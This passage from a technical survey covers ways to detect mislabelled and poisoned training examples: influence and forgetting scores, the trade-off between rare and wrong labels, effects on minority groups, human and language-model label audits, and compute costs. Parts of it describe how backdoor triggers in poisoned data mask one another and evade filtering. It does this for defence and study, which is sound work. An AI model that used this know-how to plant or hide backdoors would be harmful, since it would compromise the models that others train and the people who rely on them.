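For ten poisoned examples, this error is 0.13 if each model trains on 80% of the data, but 0.65 if each trains on 10%, because many models then train on none of the other nine. With 250 poisoned examples, each model would have to train on only about 0.4% of the data for the error to be near 0.65. Models trained on so little data also make more mistakes on clean examples, especially rare ones, so using small training subsets works best against small groups of poisoned examples.

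Trusted reference data avoids masking. A model trained only on clean examples gives the trigger no weight, so in the ridge example its error on every poisoned label is 1, however many there are. Collecting enough trusted data can be difficult. Chen and colleagues note that earlier backdoor defences assumed 10,000 to 60,000 trusted images for MNIST. The approach also depends on the poisoned label contradicting the rest of the input. A model trained on trusted data would probably have a high loss on a stop sign labelled as a speed limit, but its loss on a mildly negative story about a politician's childhood might be ordinary.

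## Why rare and difficult examples are flagged too

When Kaiser and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 by LSI, the highest-scoring birds included ostriches that faced the camera and filled the frame. Their labels are correct, but a model trained on the other birds would probably fail to recognize an ostrich, so training on one changes the weights a good deal. Training on a sparrow labelled "frog" would do the same. Both examples therefore get high scores, and the ostrich's may well be higher.

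### Rare and wrong examples in the same formula

The ridge regression from the discussion of backdoors shows how this happens. Suppose each example belongs to one type, such as ostriches, and each type has its own feature, equal to 1 for its members and 0 for other examples. Labels are 1 or −1. With λ = 1, the weight for a type with k examples is the sum of their labels divided by k + 1. If all k labels are right, removing one example changes the weight by 1/(k(k + 1)). If exactly one label is wrong, removing that example changes the weight by (2k − 1)/(k(k + 1)).

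If the type is as common among the validation inputs as in the training set, F-SI is proportional to k times the squared change. The table gives F-SI relative to its value for an example that is the only one of its type.

| Examples of the type | Right label | Wrong label, all others right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.000004 | 0.16 |

The only example of its kind gets the same score whether its label is right or wrong, because no similar example shows what the label should be. That score is about six times as high as the score of one mislabelled example among 99 correctly labelled ones, so someone checking the highest scores first would reach a correctly labelled rare example before a mislabelled common one.

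Held-out predictions separate the two cases better in this model. For the lone example, a model trained on the rest predicts 0, halfway between the classes. For the example with the wrong label among 99 right ones, it predicts −0.99, nearly the opposite of the label. Real networks make more confident predictions on unfamiliar inputs. BERT confidently predicted the wrong label for the correctly labelled sentence pair on table tennis and ping pong, which is why that pair had such a low PVI.

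### Cats among dogs, and the cost of removing them

Harutyunyan and colleagues found the same effect in real images. They built a two-class task from CIFAR-10, with one class of 4,000 deer and one "pets" class of 4,000 dogs and 200 cats. With a pretrained ResNet-18, the cats tended to have higher F-SI than the dogs, although they had added no wrong labels. They present this as a way to detect under-represented hidden subclasses. The evidence is a histogram. They did not repeat the test with 200 dogs and 4,000 cats, so part of the difference may arise because cats are harder to tell from deer.

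Examples from rare classes and varied sources also score high. In the plant-disease task, the rare classes had higher F-SI on average. In a digit task with 500 MNIST images and 500 photographs of house numbers, the house numbers scored far higher, presumably because they vary more. A single cut-off for the whole dataset would flag mostly house numbers, even if they were carefully labelled.

To test how such examples affect accuracy, Harutyunyan and colleagues removed growing shares of the 1,000 MNIST 4s and 9s and retrained. Removing the highest-scoring examples hurt test accuracy most, and removing the lowest-scoring ones had little effect at first. But once more than about 80% of the data was gone, a network trained only on the highest-scoring examples did worse than one trained on the same number of the lowest-scoring. The few highest-scoring examples left included outliers, while the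 lowest-scoring were mostly typical digits. Unusual examples were therefore useful when the training set also contained typical ones, but worked poorly in place of them.

Kaiser and colleagues split each class of CIFAR-10 into thirds by LSI and trained a separate model on each third. For the small probe model, the middle third gave the best test accuracy. The model fitted the lowest third almost perfectly but did less well on new images, and it could not fit the highest third well. They suggest that low-scoring examples are disposable or even harmful. Their test with a ResNet-9, a larger network trained from scratch, is evidence against this, because the lowest third was only slightly worse than the middle one and the highest third gave the worst test accuracy. They did not train on a random third, so it is unclear whether the middle third is better than a random one. Neither experiment supports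 deleting everything above a cut-off, since the highest third may still improve accuracy when combined with the other two.

### Why accuracy can depend on single examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a theoretical reason to keep odd examples. Image and text data tend to be long-tailed, with a few common types and many rare ones that together make up a large share of the data. A dataset of n examples will therefore contain some types exactly once. Such a type may account for about 1/n of all future inputs, and then memorizing its one label improves accuracy on the whole type. Or it may be so rare that it almost never appears again, and memorizing it barely helps. A single example isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, so a learning algorithm can benefit from the useful examples only by memorizing the useless ones too.

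The cost of not memorizing depends on how common a type is likely to be, given that it appeared once. If α is the frequency of a type, drawn from some prior distribution, this expected frequency is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

Each lone example (the only one of its type) that the model gets wrong adds τ₁ to the model's expected error, compared with the best possible algorithm. Feldman calculates this for n = 50,000 examples and 50,000 types whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, where the i-th most common type has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Then τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are lone examples. With ten classes, a model that has not memorized a lone example still guesses its label correctly one time in ten, so memorizing none of them adds 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, to the error. The best possible error in this setting is about 15%.

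Feldman's argument applies only to examples that are alone in their type. This makes it narrower than some later summaries, such as *SoK*, which describes mislabelled examples and useful rare ones as statistically indistinguishable during training. If a mislabelled example has many similar examples with correct labels, a model can infer the right label from them, and memorizing the wrong one may do harm. Memorizing a lone example's label is worthwhile as long as that label is more likely than any other to be right, though the benefit shrinks as its lead over the next most likely label shrinks. Someone cleaning a dataset could apply the same rule and keep an unusual example unless there is positive evidence against its label.

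Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on ImageNet. Removing the roughly 32% of examples with memorization scores of at least 0.3 lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The removed set included mislabelled images, and removing those may have helped accuracy, so the correctly labelled ones probably contributed more than the difference suggests. They also found 1,641 pairs in which a memorized training image substantially improved predictions for one test image of the same class. These pairs involved 1,462 test images, about 3% of the test set, and 1,298 of those each depended on a single training image. In most pairs, the two images look alike.

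*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features. However, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the earlier proofs that memorization is necessary apply to typical datasets. It adds that memorization may reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong.

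### Too little data or no clear answer

A photograph of an ostrich is difficult to classify because the training set contains too few ostriches, and adding more would solve the problem. Uncertainty that more data would remove is called epistemic. A film review that is equally positive and negative is difficult because readers disagree about its label, and they would still disagree if there were more data. This kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric. Feldman's theory covers only epistemic uncertainty, because it assumes that all examples of a type have the same true label.

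Adding similar examples would show whether an example is rare, mislabelled or ambiguous. Suppose a simple model has seen m similar examples, a of them with the label in question, and gives that label a probability of (a + 1)/(m + 2). The table below shows what the PVI would be, in bits, if the two classes were equally common. The similar examples are all correctly labelled in the columns for rare examples and wrong labels, and evenly divided between the two labels in the ambiguous case.

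| Similar examples seen | Rare but right | Ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0 | −2.3 |
| 98 | 0.99 | 0 | −5.6 |

With no similar examples, the three cases look identical.

Ambiguous examples also appear at the top of LSI rankings. Kaiser and colleagues show a high-scoring review of a wartime propaganda film that complains of scare tactics but calls the film "a window into the past". Among the children's X-rays they studied, the average LSI of the three classes followed the order of difficulty a radiologist described. Telling bacterial from viral pneumonia is hard even for experts, so a high score in those classes is weaker evidence of a mistake than among normal X-rays.

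### Attempts to tell rare from wrong

In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) measure how quickly a network forgets training examples. They split the dataset in half and train a network on the first half until it fits every label. They then train it only on the second half and record the epoch after which it never again classifies a given example from the first half correctly. Examples that the network forgets after few epochs are suspicious.

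The ridge regression explains why this might work. The second half contains many correctly labelled sparrows, which push the prediction for a mislabelled sparrow back towards its true class. If it contains no ostriches, training on it barely changes the ostrich's weight. Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models with more weights than examples, assuming that different types have almost nothing in common. After long enough training, the network forgets the rare example too, so the method depends on timing. It also depends on the learning rate, since the network may forget nothing if the rate is very low and everything if it is too high.

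They randomly changed 10% of the labels in both halves, then compared forgetting time with measures from the first round of training. The table gives the AUROC for finding the wrong labels. Learning time is the epoch after which the network always classifies an example correctly. The last column combines learning time with forgetting time.

| Dataset | Learning time | Number of correct epochs | Average confidence | Forgetting time | Combined |
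|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.965 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Imagenette | 0.834 | 0.912 | 0.786 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.865 | 0.926 |

In the paper's own figures, average confidence beats forgetting time on CIFAR-10 and counting correct epochs beats it on CIFAR-100, although the paper states that forgetting time is best on every dataset.

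The stronger argument for forgetting time is that it spares correct examples that learning time would flag. Maini and colleagues merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20, each made of five subclasses with 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images. Over 20 random versions of this dataset, learning time depended strongly on subclass size, while forgetting time hardly did. Removal tests on CIFAR-10 also support forgetting time. With noisy labels, removing quickly forgotten examples improved test accuracy, while removing slowly learned ones helped little more than random removal. With the original labels, removing slowly learned examples did more harm than random removal, and removing quickly forgotten ones did less.

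Forgetting does not overcome Feldman's objection, because the model would remember a mislabelled ostrich just as well as a correctly labelled one. It separates labels that other examples contradict from labels that they don't, so it would miss an error that also occurs throughout the second half. Scoring every example would also require repeating the procedure with the halves swapped.

Another approach compares each training example with examples of known types. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues) had already described each example by two numbers from a single training run, the model's average confidence in the example's label and how much that confidence varied between epochs. *Metadata Archaeology* (Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the whole loss curve. Its method starts with 250 prepared training examples for each of several categories, including typical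 images, atypical images, noisy images and images with random labels. After the model has trained on all the data, the method finds the 20 prepared examples whose loss curves are closest to that of the example being checked. If 14 of the 20 have random labels, the estimated probability of a wrong label is 0.7.

On ImageNet, the model learned typical images fastest and images with random labels slowest, and the method was good at assigning held-out prepared examples to their categories. Siddiqui and colleagues report that it also matches more complicated methods at correcting labels and at finding minority-group examples. However, because it had no category for ambiguity, the method also placed ambiguous pictures in the random-label category, such as images with several objects where more than one label would fit.

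Some of the reference examples for the "atypical" category are likely to be label errors. Siddiqui and colleagues filled the category with the 250 images that had the lowest consistency scores, which measure how often networks predict an image's label without having trained on it. Feldman and Zhang note that this score is typically 1 minus their memorization score, and that highly memorized images are a mixture of atypical and mislabelled ones. Anyone using the method should first check those 250 images by hand.

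Data augmentation is an easy way to imitate collecting more data. It trains the model on altered copies of an image, such as crops and reflections. In the ridge regression, nine copies of a lone example bring its prediction to 0.9 of its label, whether the label is right or wrong. Nine copies of a wrong label among 99 right ones leave the prediction at −0.83. How quickly the model learns the copies would then distinguish contradicted labels from lone ones, as forgetting does. But the copies only repeat the original label, so augmentation can't show whether a lone label is right.

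Ranking examples within each class is simpler. Kaiser and colleagues did this for their thirds because LSI differs between classes. It would also stop a search from flagging most of a rare or difficult class. But flagging the top 5% of every class ignores the possibility that one class has many more errors than another, and George and colleagues found that filtering by class helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Ranking within classes also doesn't protect groups without labels of their own. In the pets task, the top 5% of the class would be 210 images, enough to include all 200 cats.

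### What filtering does to minority groups

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 examples come from a minority group and that 5% of labels are wrong in both groups. A score cut-off flags 80% of the mislabelled examples in each group, but also 5% of the correctly labelled examples in the majority and 30% in the minority. Deleting everything flagged would remove about 9% of the majority and 32% of the minority. Nearly half of the deleted majority examples would have had wrong labels, compared with one in eight of the deleted minority examples. Minority examples would also become rarer, so the leave-one-out scores of those that remain would rise in a second round.

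Feldman calculates how much more accuracy a small group can lose when memorization is limited. In one example, two groups each have 5,000 types, ten classes and Zipf frequencies, but one has 50,000 examples and the other has 10,000. Limiting every memorization score to one half adds about 1.5 percentage points of error in the larger group and 3.5 in the smaller. By the same formula, deleting every example that is the only one of its type would add about 3 and 8 points. A more varied group can also lose more accuracy. With 50,000 examples but 25,000 types, limiting memorization adds 3.1 points of error.

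Feldman cites effects measured for interventions related to filtering. Training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the model, reduced accuracy more for smaller groups, and so did compressing networks. The evidence for filtering itself is indirect. The removal tests by Harutyunyan and colleagues and by Maini and colleagues report overall test accuracy, which could stay level while accuracy for a small group fell.

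Exempting minority groups from checks would not be safe either. Feldman says that in most benchmark datasets, only relatively atypical examples are mislabelled. If so, rare groups contain a disproportionate share of the real errors as well as the false alarms. Checking a random sample of flagged examples from each group would show how many are errors, which is a better basis for choosing a cut-off than the score alone.

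Forgetting time may protect rare subclasses, but it can fail to protect minority examples that resemble the majority of another class. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from airplanes, the earliest forgotten images included airplanes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones. Their labels were right, but the network had learned to associate blue with airplanes and green with horses, and the second half of the data reinforced this. The same could happen in the hate-speech dataset where words from African-American English predicted the label "offensive". A post that contains such a word but is correctly labelled "not offensive" contradicts the pattern, so a detector would tend to flag it. Deleting such posts would remove examples that could correct the model's bias.

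## Using the scores to clean a dataset

Suppose that 3% of the labels in a dataset of 100,000 examples are wrong, and that a detector flags 80% of the wrong labels and 5% of the right ones. This is a good detector, with an AUROC of 0.96 if the scores in each group are normally distributed with the same spread. It flags 2,400 of the 3,000 wrong labels, but also 4,850 of the 97,000 right ones, so only 33% of the 7,250 labels it flags are wrong.

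With 100 poisoned examples instead of 3,000 wrong labels, the same rates give 80 true flags and 4,995 false ones, so only 1.6% of the flags are correct. This estimate is optimistic because poisoned examples can mask one another.

Flagging multiplies the odds that an example is bad by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which here is 80/5, or 16. The odds rise from 3:97 to 48:97 for the wrong labels, and from 1:999 to 16:999 for the poison. For half of the flags to be correct, the multiplier would have to be about 32 for the wrong labels and 999 for the poison. To reach 999, a detector that catches 80% of the poison could flag at most 0.08% of the clean examples.

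Deleting everything flagged would lower the share of wrong labels from 3% to 0.65%, but it would also remove two correctly labelled examples for every mislabelled one. This loss of 5% of the good data would fall more heavily on rare groups, whereas a random loss of the same size might do little harm. Automatic deletion works much worse against the poison because it leaves 20 poisoned examples, which in the ridge regression used earlier are enough to give the trigger 95% of its full weight.

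Human review makes better use of the same flags. At 30 seconds each, checking the 7,250 flagged examples takes about 60 hours. Finding 2,400 errors by checking examples at random would take about 670 hours, so the detector saves about 90% of the work even though two thirds of its flags are false alarms. Only one in every 63 flags for poisoning would be a poisoned example. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 2% of clean examples would reject 100 of them, more than the 80 poisoned examples flagged.

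### Choosing the cut-off

The simplest cut-off is a review budget. Someone who has time for 1,000 checks reviews the 1,000 examples at the top of the ranking. If the scores are normally distributed as above, about 880 of these would be errors. The next 2,000 checks would find about 910 more, and checking the remaining 4,250 flagged examples would find only about 610. A budget assumes only that the ranking is good near the top, but it doesn't show how many errors remain further down. Checking a random sample of unflagged examples can provide an estimate. With the original cut-off, 1,000 such checks would find six or seven errors.

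Reviewing a small number of examples also suits a search for poison. Under the same assumptions, about 25 of the 100 highest-scoring examples would be poisoned, and confirming just one may reveal a trigger that the reviewer can search for.

With a validation set, the user can retrain the model at several cut-offs and keep the one that gives the lowest validation loss. The validation labels must be right, because noisy labels tend to make removing nothing look best, and the set must include enough examples from rare groups. George and colleagues tried removing from 0% to 90% of the data in steps of 10 percentage points, which would be too coarse for a dataset with 3% errors. The validation set must also be large enough to detect a small improvement. With 1,000 validation examples, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is as large as many of the gains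 from cleaning.

Planting known errors gives a way to choose a cut-off without clean data. In *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) move a random share of the examples into an invented class. The share is 1/(c + 1), where c is the number of real classes, or about 446 of 45,000 images for CIFAR-100. They use an invented class because a random real label might correct an example that was already mislabelled. They then flag every other example whose AUM (its average margin over training) is no higher than the 99th percentile for the planted ones. A second run plants different examples so that those planted in the first can be checked too. Both runs stop about halfway through training, so together they take about as much compute as one normal run.

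If real errors score like planted ones, this cut-off catches 99% of them, but it puts no limit on false alarms. The assumption fails when errors follow a pattern. If 40% of birds have the label "dog", the network learns to give "dog" a probability of about 0.4 for every bird. An invented eleventh class gets only about 0.09, so the planted examples score much worse than the real errors, and the cut-off misses many of the real errors. On CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, cleaning lowered the test error from 43.3% to 12.5%. When Pleiss and colleagues instead moved 40% of the labels in each class to the next class, cleaning lowered the test error only from 43.7% to 41.3%.

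Using a separate cut-off for each class protects difficult classes from being flagged too heavily, but flagging the same share of every class misses many errors when they are concentrated in one class. If a class of 1,000 examples has 200 wrong labels, flagging 3% of it finds at most 30 of them. Confident learning instead bases each class's threshold on its average predicted probability, on the assumption that a low average reflects a difficult class, but many wrong labels can also lower the average.

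### Audits in which people checked the flags

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports the largest human check of such flags. They ran confident learning on ten widely used datasets and showed each flagged example to five paid workers, except in the two largest datasets, where the workers checked a random sample of the flags. The workers could choose the original label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. An example counted as an error if fewer than three workers accepted the original label.

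| Dataset | Flags checked | Confirmed as errors | Model's label accepted instead | Share of dataset wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15% | 10% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 20% | 7% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 26% | 14% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 2,360 | 19% | 9% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 54% | 26% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 75% | 42% | 10.12% |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 93 | 88% | 24% | 1.09% |
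| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 55% | 13% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | 1,000 | 73% | 30% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 90% | not reported | 1.35% |

On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags. The base rate of errors explains only some of the variation. MNIST has the fewest errors and the lowest confirmation rate, but AudioSet has far fewer errors than CIFAR-100 and a much higher confirmation rate. The last column is a lower bound, because nobody checked the unflagged examples. False alarms were typically unusual views, such as a close-up of part of a sewing machine or an airport runway seen from inside an aeroplane.

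Many confirmed errors had no clear replacement label. On ImageNet, a majority accepted the model's suggestion for 1,428 of the 2,916 errors, both labels for 597 and neither for 293. The other 598 had no majority.

More recent audits use language models to find suspicious examples, to review them, or both. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) examined MedCalc-Bench, a set of questions that ask for a medical score based on a patient's notes. The original answers relied on details that GPT-4 had extracted from the notes. Ye and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro check each of the 1,047 test answers five times, and it marked 279 of them (26.6%) as wrong at least four times. The model then worked out every answer again without seeing the original. Finally, physicians computed the answers to 50 questions on which the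 old and new answers disagreed strongly. The original answer matched the physician's in 10 cases, so about 80% of these flags were correct. The new answer matched in 37 cases and was wrong in the other 13.

Ye and colleagues also measured the effect on training by training two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on the same 4,593 questions, one with the original answers and one with the new ones. On the 50 questions that physicians had answered, the first copy averaged 38.4% accuracy late in training and the second 51.9%. This gap of 13.5 percentage points is larger than it would be on typical questions, because the 50 were chosen for disagreement. The gap was 8.7 points on 887 test questions graded against the new answers, though this grading favours the copy trained on answers from the same source. On three related test sets, the gap was about one point.

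Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use the results of 40 to 91 language models to look for faulty benchmark questions. Models that do well overall should also do better on each sound question, so a question that breaks this pattern is suspicious. Reviewers, most of them specialists in the subject, checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks and confirmed faults in up to 84% of them.

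Truong and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 language model review the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They report a precision of 98%, but this may be the share of all 100 questions that o1 judged correctly, because 98% precision would require about 50 flagged questions and only about 30 were invalid. Nearly all the invalid questions had grading faults, such as a grader that accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". A dataset with 3% errors would be a harder test, because the same false-alarm rate would produce many more false flags for each real error.

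Agreement among models does not reliably show that a label is wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, flags a question if at least half of the models choose the same answer and it differs from the official one. GPT-5.4 searched authoritative sources on the web and upheld only 23.8% of the flags it checked. Two people then reviewed 50 of its verdicts and found two mistakes and two cases that the evidence could not settle. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), a manual review confirmed eight of 11 findings (73%) on seven tasks.

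*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that language models detect label errors more precisely when they are more confident, and that larger ensembles of models and prompts do better than smaller ones. Repeated runs of one model help less because, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, they can all misread a scoring rule in the same way.

None of these audits ranked examples by F-SI, LSI or PVI, although confident learning is closely related to PVI.

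### What to do with a flagged example

When most flags are false alarms, replacing every flagged label with the model's prediction adds more errors than it removes. If the 100,000 examples above had two classes, this would correct 2,400 labels and spoil 4,850, raising the number of wrong labels from 3,000 to 5,450. With two classes, automatic relabelling reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the flags are right. With more classes, the replacement can be wrong even when the flag is right. In the ten-dataset audit, a majority of workers accepted the model's label for at most 42% of flags.

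More false alarms are acceptable when the goal is removal. Pleiss and colleagues used the planted-error cut-off to remove 17.8% of WebVision50, a set of about 100,000 web images, and test error fell from 21.4% to 19.8%. Removing 13% of CIFAR-100 lowered the error from 33.0% to 31.8%, whereas removing examples at random raised it. If the CIFAR-100 training set has about the same error rate as the workers confirmed in its test set, more than half of the removed images had correct labels. On ImageNet, removing 2.7% of the images changed the error from 24.2% to 24.4%. About 6% of the labels used to measure that error are wrong, so this difference is too small to show harm or benefit.

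In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) directly compared removal and relabelling on preference data, which is used to train language models to give better responses. Each example has a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. Yeh and Li tested 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets. The most successful method uses six reward models, which score the quality of responses, and flags a pair if most of them score the rejected response higher. Yeh and Li then either removed the flagged pairs or swapped their labels, and trained Llama3-8B on the result. The table gives the average score a separate reward model gave the trained model's responses.

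| Dataset | No cleaning | Flagged pairs removed | Flagged labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing flagged pairs worked better than swapping their labels on all four datasets, and swapping was worse than no cleaning on three. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 flagged and 50 unflagged pairs from HelpSteer2. Many flagged prompts were poor, such as just a greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. Both responses to such prompts tend to be poor, so swapping the label doesn't help. Some of the flagged labels were also correct. Yeh and Li do not report what fraction of the flags were right. They also used reward models for both the cleaning and the grading, so shared preferences may explain part of the gain.

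The amount removed matters as well. Yeh and Li also ranked pairs by the difference in reward between the preferred and rejected responses, and removed the lowest 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. They conclude that removing 20% to 30% works best. However, on UltraFeedback the average reward was lower than without cleaning at all four percentages, and it fell further as they removed more.

Swapping labels sometimes helps. *RLTHF* (2025) swapped 25% of the labels in the same Anthropic dataset and 20% in a set of summaries, choosing the pairs whose labels a reward model contradicted. The language models trained on the swapped labels improved more than those trained on the originals. That experiment did not test removal, so it shows only that swapping can be better than leaving the labels alone. When Yeh and Li tried a similar method on the Anthropic data, the average reward fell from 6.00 to 5.25. The two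 experiments measured success differently, which may explain part of the conflict.

Relabelling worked better than removal for training search systems. Each training example has a question, one or more passages that answer it, and similar passages labelled irrelevant. Many of the "irrelevant" passages actually answer the question. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used two language models to find these mislabelled passages, then retrained a search model on several versions of the data. On seven test sets unlike the training data, ranking quality (where 1 is perfect) was 0.425 with the original labels, 0.423 after discarding every affected question, 0.431 after discarding only the mislabelled passages, and 0.445 after relabelling those passages as relevant.

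Discarding the affected questions did not help because it removed about half of the dataset. Relabelling worked even though the language models were imperfect reviewers. On 670 passages that people also judged, the better model's agreement with them beyond chance was 0.39, where 1 would be complete agreement. The correction was also simpler than in the preference data, since a passage that answers the question can be added to the others labelled relevant.

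Down-weighting an example is a compromise between keeping it and deleting it. In the ten-label mean, giving the single wrong label a weight of one third lowers the error from 0.1 to about 0.036. Down-weighting suits examples near the cut-off, where the user is least certain. However, a network trained for long enough can still memorize a down-weighted label. Pleiss and colleagues compared their filter with a method that learns a weight for each example and class. On WebVision50 the learned weights left the test error almost unchanged, at 21.5%, and on CIFAR-100 they raised it from 33.0% to 36.4%.

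Another option is to remove only the label and keep the input, then train with a method that learns from labelled and unlabelled data together. George and colleagues point out that this preserves the original mix of inputs, including rare ones. In the job above, it would still discard 4,850 correct labels but would keep all 7,250 inputs. This makes sense only if the inputs are sound, because it would also keep damaged images and backdoor triggers. A model that has already learned the backdoor could label inputs containing the trigger as the attacker intended.

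### Scoring again after each round

Leave-one-out scores depend on which other examples are present, so each removal makes the remaining scores out of date. In the ten-label mean with three wrong labels, removing one wrong label raises the ratio of squared scores, wrong to correct, from about 5.4 to about 12, and removing a second raises it to 49. Correcting the labels instead raises it to 16 and then 81. Errors that were hard to detect in the first round because of other errors therefore become easier to find in later rounds.

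Rescoring also makes false alarms worse if nobody checks the flags. Suppose the training set has four correctly labelled ostriches and an automatic filter deletes three. In the ridge regression, removing the last one now has ten times the effect it had before, so its F-SI is 100 times as high. The second round would probably delete it too. Repeated scoring is therefore safest when a person or another reliable source has confirmed each correction.

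George and colleagues trace repeated filtering back to 1976. In each round, the detector trains only on the examples that the previous round kept. This process needs a stopping rule, because some examples rank lowest even in a clean dataset. Removing 5% of the remaining examples in each of ten rounds would delete 40% of the dataset. A better rule is to check a batch of flagged examples after each round and stop when too few of them are errors.

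Rescoring after every correction is usually impractical, so corrections have to be made in batches. Copies of the same input should be in the same batch, since they can hide one another's errors.

### Cost at realistic sizes

The table below estimates the compute needed to score a whole ten-class dataset once. A "run" means one ordinary training run on that dataset, so a run takes about ten times as long if the dataset has ten times as many examples. The estimates assume runs of 100 epochs with batches of 128.

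| Score | 100,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Loss early in training, or AUM | At most about 1 run | At most about 1 run |
| PVI with five-fold cross-validation | 4 runs | 4 runs |
| TracIn with five checkpoints | About 0.05 runs, after training | About 0.05 runs, after training |
| Self-influence with EK-FAC | A few passes over the data | A few passes over the data |
| Self-influence, iterative method | About 1,300 runs | About 1,300 runs |
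| LSI with a small probe model | 3 days on one H100 | 300 days on one H100 |
| F-SI, linearized | 4 terabytes of memory | 400 terabytes of memory |
| Memorization score, 4,000 networks | 2,800 runs | 2,800 runs |
| Exact leave-one-out | 100,000 runs | 1,000,000 runs |

The LSI figures are extrapolated from the 18 hours that Kaiser and colleagues needed for CIFAR-10, assuming that the time grows with the square of the dataset's size. A larger dataset has more examples to leave out, and each retraining takes longer. The LSI work can be split across many processors, but F-SI is harder to scale because its matrix takes so much memory.

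The amount of computation self-influence needs depends mostly on how the curvature is computed. Zhu and Cangelosi note that each step of the iterative method takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and that accurate results often require thousands of steps. The table assumes 1,000 steps per example. Storing the full Hessian of a network with 11 million weights would take about 480 terabytes, so an approximation like EK-FAC is the only practical choice for networks of that size.

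A quick first pass can make a slow score practical to use. If filtering by the loss early in training reduces the 100,000 examples to 7,250, LSI needs only 7,250 retrainings, which would take about five hours instead of three days. F-SI gains less from a shortlist because its matrix still has to include every training example.

However, a second stage helps only if it adds information the first lacks. Early loss and LSI both depend largely on how badly the other examples predict the label, so if one wrongly flags an ostrich, the other probably will too. A person or a language model can recognize an ostrich from knowledge gained outside the dataset. Suppose this reviewer accepts 90% of the true flags and only 5% of the false ones. The 7,250 flags would shrink to about 2,400, of which 90% would be errors. The reviewer cannot recover the 600 errors that the first pass missed, so the first cut-off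 should be loose.

The saving also depends on how much the first pass rules out. Thakur and colleagues screened about 680,000 training questions with GPT-4o-mini, then had GPT-4o re-examine the flagged ones. At their prices from May 2025, GPT-4o-mini cost 12% as much as GPT-4o for the same text. But it flagged about 449,000 questions, or 66%, so the two stages together cost roughly 78% as much as using GPT-4o on everything. If the first pass had flagged 7.25%, as in the job above, the total would have been about 19%. Thakur and colleagues considered even the two-stage method too expensive for datasets of one to ten million questions, and suggested trying open models instead.
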